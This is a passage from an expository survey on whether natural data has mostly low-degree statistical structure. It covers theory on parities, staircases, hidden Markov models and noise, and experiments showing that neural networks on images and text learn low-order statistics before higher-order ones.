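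Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) make the role of these correlations explicit in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They prove that a deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of its input, can learn these trees from about m^L examples when trained one layer at a time. The result requires that the patches match the tree's branching and that the rules satisfy conditions that exclude degenerate cases.

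Ren and colleagues' general recipe requires the label to correlate with the lower-level parts, so that the first layer can start learning before the later layers have learned anything. Parity rules don't meet this requirement. Ren and colleagues say the recipe is sufficient for learning, not necessary, but they also cite evidence that hierarchical functions without such correlations can be hard even for deep networks to learn. They prove only that deep networks succeed. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture.

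Transformers also learn such trees in stages. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses trees with four levels, 16 leaves and four symbols, in which some expansions are more likely than others. It then filters the data by cutting the tree at a chosen level. Below the cut, the rules stay the same. Each symbol at the cut still depends on the root but no longer on the other symbols at that level, so correlations survive only within blocks of leaves.

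Each version has an exact algorithm that gives the best possible predictions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer on the unfiltered data and compared its predictions with those of each algorithm. Early in training, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of the algorithms for heavily filtered data. They then moved towards those of the algorithms that include correlations over longer distances, and finally matched those of the algorithm for the full tree. The order was the same when the transformer predicted the root and when it filled in hidden leaves.

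Two distant leaves can have a strong pairwise correlation, so distance in the sequence is not the same as degree. This experiment also depends on rules that leave simple clues. With parity rules and equally likely expansions, each symbol at any cut below the root would be independent of the root. The filtered data would then contain no information about the root, so the transformer would have no early stages to pass through.

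### Applying the results to real data

These theorems start from a known function or a known set of rules. To apply them to photographs or text, someone would have to show that the data has low-order correlations leading towards its high-order structure. The success of neural networks on such data is only partial evidence of this, because it suggests that the structure they learned was reachable but doesn't rule out a large parity they never found.

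The size of the coefficients matters as well as their presence. Adding 0.01x₁ + 0.01x₁x₂ to the parity x₁x₂x₃ reduces its leap from 3 to 1, but a learner needs more than 10,000 examples to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from sampling error. If n is 100, this is no better than learning the parity alone, which takes n² = 10,000 steps. Almost any small random change to a function makes all its coefficients nonzero and its leap 1, so the leap predicts training time only when the lower-degree terms are large enough to detect.

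Biased inputs can supply large steps because they add lower-degree terms to a parity. For this reason, Abbe and colleagues include sparse parities of biased bits in a broader version of their staircase definition.

Staircase structure, like degree, depends on the choice of variables. In terms of the running products y₁, y₂ and y₃ from the earlier example, f becomes y₁ + y₂ + y₃, which has degree 1. The plain sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ becomes y₁ + y₁y₂ + y₂y₃, a merged staircase. Other changes of variables can remove the lower steps.

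## Why might natural data have mostly low-degree structure?

Even without measuring it, we have reasons to expect natural data to have mostly low-degree structure. Physical forces act among a few variables at a time, and noise weakens high-degree terms more than low-degree ones. Scientists have also learned many laws of nature from examples, which would have been very hard if those laws were large parities. All of these reasons have exceptions, and the last may partly reflect which data people choose to study.

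### Energy functions of low degree

The probability that a physical system at a fixed temperature is in state x is proportional to e^(−H(x)), where H(x) is the state's energy in units set by the temperature, so states of lower energy are more likely. We can define H(x) for any dataset as −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x, and ask what degree H has as a polynomial in the recorded variables. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that the energy functions of physics usually have degree 2 to 4. The energy function of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4.

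An energy function of low degree has far fewer coefficients. A general energy function of 100 bits has about 10³⁰, while one of degree 4 has at most 4.1 million. Locality and symmetry reduce the number further. Lin and colleagues give the example of a series of air pressures recorded by a microphone. For 1,000 pressures, a quadratic energy function has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring pressures interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the same rule also holds at every moment, only three remain.

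Several facts favour low degrees. Near a resting state, a few low-order Taylor terms approximate a smooth energy function. When an observer sees only large-scale quantities, higher-order terms tend to become negligible, an effect physicists study as renormalization. Sums of many small independent effects are approximately Gaussian, and the energy function of a Gaussian is quadratic. Lin and colleagues also note that the most random distribution with given low-order moments has a low-degree energy function. This last point is weaker because it describes what an analyst who knows only those moments should assume, and the real system may have further structure.

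If the recorded variables include everything in the system, a low-degree energy function H rules out large parities. Suppose H has degree at most 4 and any four of the bits look like independent fair coins. The system's distribution is the most random one with the same moments up to degree 4. Independent fair coins have those moments and are the most random distribution possible, so all the bits must be independent. A noisy parity of n bits needs an energy term of degree n.

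But datasets rarely include every variable in the system. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that discarding some variables, or recording complicated functions of them, usually produces a complicated distribution even when the original energy function was simple.

### A parity made from three-variable rules

Imagine a stairwell lamp that changes state whenever someone presses a switch. Let x_t be −1 if someone presses a switch in minute t and +1 otherwise, and let h_t be the state of the lamp after that minute. If the lamp starts at h₀ = +1, its state follows the rule

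h_t = h_(t−1) x_t.

The presses −, +, −, − produce the lamp states −, −, +, −. The same rule applies every minute and involves three variables that are next to each other in time. The energy function is a sum of terms −J·h_(t−1)x_t h_t, with a single coefficient J that is large if the lamp is reliable. It has degree 3 and is local and symmetric.

Now suppose that the presses are independent fair coins, and that an analyst records all of them but sees the lamp only at the end. To find the distribution of the recorded variables, we add up the probabilities over both values of each hidden state. Two neighbouring rules contribute the factors

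(1 + c·h_(t−1)x_t h_t)(1 + c·h_t x_(t+1)h_(t+1)),

where c is 1 if the lamp always obeys the rule and smaller if it sometimes fails. Adding the values for h_t = +1 and h_t = −1 gives

2(1 + c²·h_(t−1)x_t x_(t+1)h_(t+1)).

Removing one hidden state therefore merges two short terms into a longer one. Removing all the hidden states leaves a single term, cⁿ·x₁x₂⋯xₙhₙ. With a reliable lamp and 100 minutes, the 101 recorded bits follow the even-parity distribution, so their dependence has order 101. An analyst who had also recorded the lamp every minute would have found a dependence of order 3.

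Even an energy function of degree 2 can produce a parity if there are more hidden variables. One example, for bits a, b, r and s that are each 0 or 1, is a large multiple of (a + b − 2r − s)². This energy is lowest when r and s are the two binary digits of a + b, so that s is the XOR of a and b, and r is the carry. If r is hidden, the other three bits follow a parity distribution almost exactly. A chain of such units gives the parity of any number of bits.

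The lamp is an example of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and each observation depends only on the current state. Such models are widely used in speech recognition and biology. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, point out that a model with four hidden states can generate noisy parity examples. Four are enough because the state only needs to hold the running product and the current bit. If noisy parity is as hard to learn as most researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn all hidden Markov models. *Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018) uses a similar chain to show that, under the same assumption, there is a limit to how well a program can compress data from an unknown source of this kind.

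Mossel and Roch also proved that an efficient algorithm can learn these models if none of their matrices of transition probabilities has a determinant too close to zero. The parity model doesn't meet this condition. Its running product and current bit can be (+, +) or (−, −), and both lead to the same new product, so these two states have the same transition probabilities and the determinant is zero. One of the algorithm's main components is a technique by Chang that uses the joint frequencies of three observed variables at a time.

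Hidden variables therefore don't always create a dependence that low-order statistics miss. They do so only if the hidden process merges states in a suitable way. Mossel and Roch note that in many applications the number of possible hidden states varies from step to step. The determinants are then often zero, and Mossel and Roch's efficient algorithm does not apply.

Recording the hidden states makes the problem much easier, just as labeling intermediate results does in chain-of-thought training. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed to learn noisy parities grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits if every example includes running products that multiply in the bits one at a time, in the same order. If the products contain no errors, the ratio of two consecutive products equals the newly included bit. A wrong candidate matches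 this ratio only half the time, so 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the right bit among 1,000.

The lamp example also shows when discarding variables simplifies a system, as it does in renormalization. If the rule holds 99% of the time, c is 0.98. The term that links all 100 presses to the final state then has a strength of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With more presses, it soon becomes negligible.

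### How errors weaken a parity

Errors in reading the bits have the same effect. Suppose an instrument misreads each bit independently with probability d. Each reading is the true bit times an error factor, which is −1 for a misreading and +1 otherwise, so it averages 1 − 2d. The parity of k readings is the true parity times k of these factors, so its correlation with the true parity is (1 − 2d)^k. The accuracy formula for multiplying noisy labels has the same form.

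| Error rate per bit | 3 bits | 20 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷ |

At an error rate of 1%, an analyst who already knew which 100 bits to multiply could detect their parity from a few hundred examples. For 1,000 bits, the analyst would need more than 10¹⁷ examples. Noise therefore makes parities of thousands of bits undetectable in most raw measurements, but leaves parities of ten or twenty bits largely intact when errors are rare. Ordinary training can't learn even these smaller parities if there are many variables to choose from.

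For other functions, noise multiplies each Fourier coefficient of degree k by (1 − 2d)^k, so the low-degree terms shrink the least. With 1% errors, the majority vote of the readings has a correlation of at least about 0.87 with the true majority, however many bits it includes. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm introduced the terms "noise stable" for functions like the majority vote and "noise sensitive" for functions like large parities in 1999.

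The formula depends on how the errors arise. If errors always flipped two bits of the parity together, the product would never change. Errors also lower the correlation only if they make the observer's record differ from the switch positions the lamp responds to. If someone presses a switch by accident, the lamp responds to the actual press, so an observer who records the switches accurately still sees an exact parity.

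Error correction can also prevent the loss. If three instruments read each bit with independent 1% errors, the majority of the three readings is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. For a parity of 1,000 bits, taking the majority raises the correlation from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.55, and five readings per bit raise it to 0.98. The structure in the raw readings still has a high degree, because each three-way majority contains only terms of degree 1 and 3, so the product of 1,000 of them has no term of degree below 1,000.

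Repetition can protect information even on unreliable hardware. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which John Martinis's group stored an ordinary bit in nine quantum bits. The stored bit had a half-life of only about 100 microseconds, but it outlasted the individual quantum bits.

The argument from noise is therefore strongest for raw physical signals. It is much weaker for digital computers and other systems that correct errors as they go. Noise leaves majority votes mostly intact, so a system that uses them to protect its bits can carry a running product through any number of steps and compute parities of any size.

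### Kalai's argument from learnability

In *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)* (2016), the mathematician Gil Kalai uses the effect of noise to explain why people can learn the laws of physics from experiments. (He is not the Kalai who helped develop the block algorithm for noisy parity.) This needs explaining because a process can be simple to run but hard to learn. For example, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz showed, under assumptions about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm can learn every function computed by a small two-layer circuit.

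Low-degree polynomials are easier to learn than high-degree ones. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 bits has at most 166,751 coefficients, and if the bits are fair and independent, a learner can estimate each coefficient from an average over examples. Kalai suggests that people can learn about natural processes because low-degree polynomials approximate those processes well.

Kalai expects this because of his work on quantum computers. In theory, these machines can efficiently sample from distributions that ordinary computers can't. He and Guy Kindler studied one version of this task, boson sampling, which uses identical particles that do not interact. They proved in 2014 that at any fixed noise level, low-degree polynomials approximate the resulting distribution well. Circuits of a fixed depth can compute this approximation, but they can't even approximate the parity of many bits.

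Kalai (2019), in *The Argument against Quantum Computers*, conjectures that the same holds for all noisy quantum devices too small to use error correction. He also proposes a broader principle that would cover many natural quantum systems. Repetition can still protect ordinary bits in nature despite this limit, because the majority vote has a good low-degree approximation.

Kalai also predicted that engineers would never reduce noise enough to build useful quantum computers. He expected attempts to fail early, including attempts to build distance-5 surface codes, which protect one qubit by spreading it over many. Later experiments count against this forecast. Aaronson (2024), in *The Google Willow thing*, reports that Google announced a 105-qubit chip with an error-corrected surface code qubit. Gidney expects qubit quality to rise sharply within a few years.

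Kalai still holds his view. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), he says that the claims of quantum advantage since 2019 directly challenge it, but he disputes the statistical evidence for them. He also defends a separate conjecture, which remains unsettled, that errors in entangled qubits are necessarily correlated in a damaging way.

His explanation of learnability requires only that noise reduces natural systems without error correction to low-degree behaviour, so building a working quantum computer would not refute it. The proof for boson sampling supports the claim about noise, as do later results on noisy quantum circuits, including an efficient classical algorithm by Aharonov, Gao and colleagues for sampling from noisy random circuits. These results cover particular models, though, and extending them to nature in general is a conjecture.

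Kalai quotes the physicist Aram Harrow's objection to the general claim that no physical device can far outperform ordinary computers. Chemists and nuclear physicists have spent decades trying to simulate molecules and nuclei, and even simulating the three or so quarks of a proton strains the largest computers. If ordinary computers could simulate all natural systems efficiently, these researchers must have overlooked a much easier method. Harrow's objection also makes it less likely that all natural quantum systems have simple low-degree descriptions.

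Low degree is also only one possible explanation for learnability. Staircase functions can have a high degree and still be easy to learn, and Gaussian elimination finds large parities when there is no noise. Success in learning a law therefore doesn't show that the law has a low degree, and it isn't evidence about processes that people have tried and failed to understand.

### Selection by the people who collect data

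Data may look low-degree because people collect and study what their methods can predict. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Position* when they discuss why neural networks learn simple statistics first. They suggest, without testing the idea, that networks may just favour patterns common in their training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may favour patterns that low-order statistics explain.

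Researchers commonly choose variables by their correlation with the outcome, which could remove high-degree dependence from the data. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 independent fair bits and an outcome. Half of the outcome's variance comes from the sum of ten bits, and the other half from the parity of ten others. The researcher keeps only the bits that correlate with the outcome at the 5% significance level. With 1,000 examples, the ten bits in the sum will almost certainly pass. Each bit in the parity has a 5% chance of passing by accident, so the chance that all ten pass is about one in 10 trillion. If even one is missing, the remaining variables contain no information about the parity, and half of the outcome's variance will look like noise.

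People make similar choices earlier and later in research. Engineers design instruments to record quantities already known to be useful, and researchers may abandon a dataset when no method predicts anything in it. Physicists, too, often choose to study phenomena that stay close to some simple state, where a Taylor expansion works.

Selection matters most for Kalai's argument, which starts from the processes people have managed to understand. It matters less for the argument from noise, since independent errors weaken a large parity whether or not anyone is looking for it. Selection also can't explain why the basic equations of physics have low degree, although it may affect which systems and variables people use to test them.

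A researcher can look for signs of selection by comparing a model's prediction errors with the known error of the instruments. If the best available model predicts an outcome almost as well as the instruments can measure it, a hidden parity could account for little of the model's error. A larger gap between the two errors could come from a hidden parity or from variables that nobody recorded.

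## What do images, text and language models show?

A more direct approach is to remove the high-order structure from real data and see how a neural network's results change. Several groups have done this with photographs and text by making copies of a dataset that keep only its low-order statistics. Most of them compare a network's results on the copies and the original at many points during training. These comparisons show when the network starts to use high-order statistics, but they don't measure how much high-order dependence the data contains.

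### Photographs reduced to means and covariances

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the means and covariances of the photographs' pixel values and drew new images from it. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian completely, so these images keep the moments of degree 1 and 2 and lose everything else. The researchers then trained two networks from the same starting weights, one on the photographs and one on the Gaussian images, and tested both on real photographs.

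For about the first 50 training steps, the two networks were equally accurate, so anything the photographs contain beyond means and covariances had not yet affected accuracy. Refinetti and colleagues also used two more realistic copies of the photographs, both made by image generators. A network trained on the first copy matched the accuracy of the network trained on the photographs for about 1,000 steps, and a network trained on the second did so for about 2,000. These figures are for ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. The same pattern appeared in other convolutional networks, image transformers, and networks that had already trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

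They call this pattern the distributional simplicity bias. They conjecture that any model trained by stochastic gradient descent to classify its inputs uses statistics of higher and higher order as training goes on.

The Gaussian copy cleanly separates degree 2 from all higher degrees. The other two copies have no known degree, because an image generator reproduces some high-order statistics and misses others. Nobody can therefore convert 1,000 or 2,000 steps into a degree such as three, ten or thirty.

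A single artificial neuron shows why networks learn low-order statistics first. Refinetti and colleagues analyse an example in which the two classes form two rectangles in a plane and the remaining inputs are noise. While the weights are small, the useful part of the gradient is the average of the label times the input. This average is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the neuron's weights first turn towards that direction. The covariances within each class then rotate the boundary to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that uses only means and covariances. Finally, fourth-order statistics move the boundary towards the best possible one.

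The boundary stays a straight line throughout training, so the neuron never learns a more complicated function, but the line comes to depend on higher-order statistics of the inputs. The distributional simplicity bias therefore concerns dependence among the inputs. This differs from what happens with staircase functions, where networks learn the low-degree terms of the label first.

### Swapping and deleting statistics

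Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should make the network assign them to the second class. Deleting all higher-order information from the images should also leave such a network's accuracy unchanged.

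The first test used images whose pixel values had been changed as little as possible to match the statistics of a target class. One version adjusts only the distribution of values at each pixel position. Applied to a photograph of a Pekinese dog with goldfish as the target, it makes the grass slightly darker and the fur reddish, and a person still sees a dog. Networks assigned images edited this way to the target class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, with a peak at about 512, but stopped doing so later in training.

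For the second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the means and covariances of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks became good at classifying these images early in training, then got worse at it while they kept improving on real images. The networks must have come to rely on structure that the generated images lack, so real images contain useful information about their class beyond means and covariances.

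Means and covariances capture more of what makes an image recognisable in some datasets than in others. Belrose and colleagues used them to generate images resembling those in several datasets. The handwritten digits were easy to read, the house numbers were harder to make out, and the CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like aeroplanes or frogs.

They also give a reason to expect this order of learning. The average loss on a dataset can be written as a Taylor series in which each term multiplies one moment of the data by a derivative of the loss. They argue that low-order terms dominate when training starts, and that higher-order terms grow as the network's derivatives come to match the data. This argument motivates the conjecture but does not prove it.

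### Diffusion models and the cost of higher orders

The classification experiments concern the statistics that distinguish one class from another. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, train without labels, so they depend on relations among the pixels themselves. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from real test images and from Gaussian images with the same means and covariances. After that, it did better on the real images. The same happened with CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces.

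Bardone and colleagues then calculated how many examples each kind of statistic requires in a simplified setting. The data has d variables and is Gaussian noise except along two directions. The first direction has a larger variance, so it shows up in the covariances. The second has the same variance as the noise, but its distribution comes partly from a coin flip, and the lowest-order statistics that differ from a Gaussian's are fourth-order.

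A denoiser with one neuron finds the first direction from slightly more than d examples. If the hidden quantities behind the two directions are independent, it needs at least about d³ examples to find the second. In general, when the lowest usable order k is at least 3, it needs about d^(k−1) examples, the same exponent as in the earlier results on learning a parity of k bits.

If the hidden quantities are positively correlated, however, slightly more than d examples are enough to find both directions, provided that the starting weights lean towards both or away from both. Finding the easy direction moves the weights towards the hard one.

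The grey photographs each have 1,024 pixels, so d³ is about a billion, while CIFAR-10 contains only 50,000 training photographs. Yet the diffusion model began to use higher-order structure after about 1,000 steps. Bardone and colleagues note that even a better algorithm, which would reduce d³ to about d², would not fully explain this speed. They think the model learned faster because higher-order statistics occur together with informative covariances in photographs, whereas their first calculation isolates them. If so, the experiment is indirect evidence for something like staircase structure in images. The evidence is indirect because the theory covers one neuron and plain gradient descent, while the experiment used a large network and a different optimiser.

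### Stories with a limited degree of interaction

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Belrose and colleagues proved that if each token is coded as a list of zeros with a single one, the moments of the data are the frequencies of token combinations, so single-token frequencies are moments of degree 1 and pair frequencies are moments of degree 2. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, or of adjacent pairs, in a large training collection. During training, the loss on this text first fell and then rose, as it had with images. Later it fell again, because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a text while reading it.

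Counting combinations soon becomes impossible as they get larger. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks that can represent interactions only up to a chosen degree, and used them to generate copies of a text. Degree here means the degree of the energy function, −ln p(x), introduced in the previous section.

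The networks learn to fill in a hidden token. A single layer adds up separate contributions from the other positions, so it captures interactions between the hidden token and one other token at a time. With two layers and a squaring operation between them, the prediction contains products of two other tokens, which gives interactions among three. Each further layer doubles the number of other tokens in a product, so the highest degree with n layers is 2^(n−1) + 1, counting the hidden token. Rende and colleagues used two, four and six layers, for highest degrees of 3, 9 and 33. An appendix to their paper instead gives the highest degree as one more than the number of layers, or 3, 5 and 7, but counting the squarings supports the first rule.

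A test of this idea used artificial sequences with known interactions among four tokens. A one-layer network reached the lowest loss possible using pairs of tokens, a two-layer network reached the lowest possible using triples, and a three-layer network reached the lowest possible overall. During training, the three-layer network's loss levelled off at the pair level and again at the triple level before falling further.

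Most of the experiments on real text used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Rende and colleagues made altered copies of 620 passages, each 128 tokens long, by repeatedly using one of the limited networks to replace tokens. The two-layer network produced phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-type network, which also fills in hidden tokens, on the original stories and measured its loss on each copy.

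| Copy | Highest degree | Loss of the BERT-type network during training |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3 | Almost no change after 10,000 steps |
| Four layers | 9 | Falls until about 30,000 steps, then levels off |
| Six layers | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| Text from the BERT-type network itself | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

The four curves coincided until about 6,000 steps, although the loss was already dropping quickly. Until then, the network did no better on the richer copies than on the simplest one, which suggests it had learned only the low-order interactions common to all of them. A small GPT-type network, which predicts the next token, behaved similarly. Its loss levelled off within 500 steps on the low-degree copies but kept falling on the others. The BERT-type network showed the same order on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with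 a vocabulary of 500 tokens and passages of 64 tokens.

When Rende and colleagues tested the limited networks on real stories, the final loss was lower with four layers than with two, and lower still with six. Some of what makes a hidden word predictable in these stories therefore seems to depend on interactions of degree higher than 3, and some on interactions of degree higher than 9. This comparison comes closer to measuring the text itself than the gaps between the curves do, since those gaps are about timing.

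Three facts weaken this conclusion. First, the six-layer network has about three times as many parameters as the two-layer one, so part of its advantage may come from size. Second, the two-layer network is far from a complete model of three-token interactions. It has about 16 million parameters, while there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose three positions out of 128 and fill them from a vocabulary of 10,000. Adding layers may therefore also improve how well the network models three-token interactions. Third, the networks rescale their activations by an amount that depends on the input, which should make the limit on degree approximate.

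The copies may also retain traces of the original text, because each one is made from a real passage through only 20 rounds of replacement. Rende and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, although 70 rounds gave similar losses.

"Degree 33" is also an upper limit. The six-layer copy may contain no interactions above degree 10 or 12, and there is no copy between degrees 9 and 33 to test this. Because the six-layer network was trained by gradient descent, its copy would probably lack a parity of 30 tokens even if the stories contained one. Language models also wrote the original TinyStories text, so it is a poor place to look for patterns that such models cannot learn.

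### A language model's output as a sum of parities

Two related methods apply the Fourier expansion directly to language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) takes one input, such as a film review, and masks some of its words. A bit for each word records whether that word is visible. The model's output, such as its score for "positive review", is a function of these bits and, like any such function, a weighted sum of parities.

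In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores each word separately counts "never" and "fails" as signs of praise. SPEX finds a term for the two words together, which reflects the double negative.

A review of 1,000 words has 2^1,000 possible masks, so SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code to choose the masks, then decodes the model's outputs to find the large terms. With the published settings, this takes roughly 38,000 masks for a review of that length. Kang and colleagues set one parameter to 5, which also roughly limits the degree of the terms SPEX can find. They chose 5 because most of the important terms had fewer than five words. So if SPEX reports no 30-word term, that is not evidence that none exists.

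The quality of the fit is better evidence. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran SPEX on 20 samples from two tasks, rating film reviews and matching images to captions, until the terms it found explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's output across random masks. The squares of the coefficients add up to this variation, so all the missing terms together, whatever their degree, account for less than 10% of it. About 200 terms matched the fit of a much longer list. Some of these terms must involve several words, because on four datasets Butler and colleagues reproduced model outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than a method that scores words separately.

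The terms also formed a hierarchy. Butler and colleagues listed the largest terms, removed one variable at a time from each, and checked whether the resulting terms were also on the list. On average, more than 80% were. Nearly 100% of the listed terms could be built up one variable at a time without leaving the list, which is close to the original definition of a staircase.

Single words can inflate the 80% figure because they pass this check automatically. Removing the only word leaves the constant term, which is normally on the list. For example, suppose the list consists of the constant, the words x₁ and x₂, and the pair x₁x₃. The pair passes only half of its check, because x₃ is missing, but the average is still 7/8. If most of the 200 terms are single words, a high average is little evidence that the larger terms pass.

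ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy to reduce the number of masked inputs about tenfold. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs, then reads the parities from the trees. Trees find staircases easily but do much worse on a sum of ten unrelated five-variable parities, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. The hierarchy figures come from SPEX, which doesn't assume any hierarchy, so the trees' bias toward staircases did not produce them.

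The degree of a term again depends on the choice of variables, because a term of degree 3 in sentences may involve dozens of words. For a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Kang and colleagues masked whole sentences instead of words. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important term of degree 3 linked exactly the three sentences that human readers had marked as needed to answer the question.

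In another example, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was already heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful term of degree 4 that joined both occurrences of the word "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

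These expansions describe how a model responds to changes in one input, not the text it was trained on. If that text contained a parity of 30 words, gradient descent would probably have missed it, and the model's output would have a low degree anyway. The masks can also conceal some of the model's high-order behaviour. Random masks hide about half the words, so only about one in a billion would trigger a response that requires 30 particular words to be visible. Such a response would hardly affect the fit, even if it determined the model's answer to the complete text.

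### Can the statistics of images explain why networks succeed?

The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) that the structure of the data is the missing part of the explanation for deep learning's success. Classical learning theory gives guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. For networks with more parameters than training examples, these guarantees are too weak to explain why they do well on new images. Batterman and Woodward conclude that real images must follow a special kind of distribution.

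Brightness in natural images usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge. This mixture of smooth areas and edges occurs at every scale, so image statistics look much the same at different resolutions. Few pictures in the training sets are ambiguous between, say, a cat and a dog. That may partly reflect how people choose pictures, which is the selection problem again.

Some researchers explain the networks' success by their preference for smooth functions. Batterman and Woodward reply that this preference helps only because images are mostly smooth. They expect networks to fail on data without this smoothness, and the experiments on large parities fit that expectation.

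Batterman and Woodward draw part of their evidence from work in the 1990s by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The strength of the brightness variations fell with their spatial frequency k roughly as 1/k^(2−η), where η is a small correction. Patterns without a preferred scale produce this kind of power law. But the spectrum depends only on covariances between pairs of pixels, so it is second-order information. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must also find correlations among more than two pixels to classify images.

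The experiments with Gaussian copies support the part of this claim about covariances, since they show that networks learn to use information that covariances leave out. But Batterman and Woodward use "high-order" for anything from third order up, and they do not claim that recognising a cat depends on a pattern that only a large group of pixels reveals.

### From above second order to order 30

A statistic of degree 4 can involve only two pixels, as the average of x₁²x₂² does. The squares matter because pixels, unlike ±1 bits, take many values. Large differences between neighbouring pixels, which occur at the edges of objects, are much more common than in a Gaussian with the same covariances. Tabulating neighbouring pairs would reveal this, so a network can outperform the Gaussian copy without using any dependence of order three.

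Dependence among three or four pixels would still be far below order 30. An image of 1,024 pixels contains about 178 million groups of three and 5 × 10⁵⁷ groups of 30. If no lower-order dependence helped a learner find a pattern of order 30, learning it would take about 10⁸⁷ examples, according to the formula of Bardone and colleagues.

A parity of order 30 could easily be planted in the grey CIFAR-10 photographs, where each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. One could choose 30 pixels and, whenever an odd number of them have odd brightness, change one of the 30 by a single level. About half the photographs would change, each by an amount too small to see. If odd and even values were previously independent and equally likely, they would remain so in any 29 of the pixels, but the number of odd values among all 30 would always be even. The means and covariances would hardly change, and both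 the classifiers and the diffusion model should train as before. The parity could instead encode whether the photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, and a network would still have to learn that from the rest of the picture.

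## What do brains, proteins, magnets and digital codes show?

The experiments on images and text show when a network starts to use high-order structure. For small groups of variables, researchers can also measure the structure directly by calculating how much of the dependence appears in pairs, how much appears only in triples, and so on.

### Dividing dependence by order

The calculation extends the earlier comparison of XOR and AND gates. Schneidman and colleagues start with the most random distribution that matches the data on every single variable. Let S₁ be its entropy. S₂ is the entropy of the most random distribution that also matches every pair, S₃ adds every triple, and so on up to Sₙ, the entropy of the data. The drop

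I_k = S_(k−1) − S_k

is the connected information of order k. It is never negative, and the drops for all orders add up to the multi-information, which is the total dependence. If a system's energy function has degree K, the connected information is zero for every order above K.

For n fair bits with even parity, any n − 1 bits are uniform, so S₁ to S_(n−1) all equal n bits. Sₙ is n − 1 bits, so all of the dependence, one bit, is at order n. If the parity is even only 90% of the time, the dependence falls to 0.53 bits but is still all at order n.

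Errors can move dependence to a different order. Suppose an XOR gate wrongly outputs 1 whenever both inputs are 1. It is then an OR gate, and all 0.81 bits of an OR gate's dependence are pairwise. Unobserved variables have similar effects. In one example from Schneidman and colleagues, a hidden bit selects between two pairwise rules, which gives the three visible bits a three-way dependence. In another, a network with only three-way interactions shows pairwise ones when part of it is hidden.

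The main practical obstacle is the number of patterns. Ten bits have 1,024 patterns, so an hour of recording can show how common each one is, but a hundred bits have about 10³⁰. Neuroscientists had already estimated the pairwise part of connected information for groups of ten cells when *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) stated that there were no known methods to compute connected information from data.

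### Ten cells in a retina

That estimate comes from a 2006 study by Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes, and noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond window. Most correlations between two cells were only a few percent, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes such weak correlations as common across many brain regions.

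These weak correlations had a large combined effect. If the cells were independent, ten of the 40 would fire in the same window about once every three weeks, but this actually happened several times a minute. For groups of ten cells, the most random distribution that matches each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation captured about 90% of the multi-information. That distribution has 55 parameters, while a full description has 1,023. Results were similar for guinea pig retinas and for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

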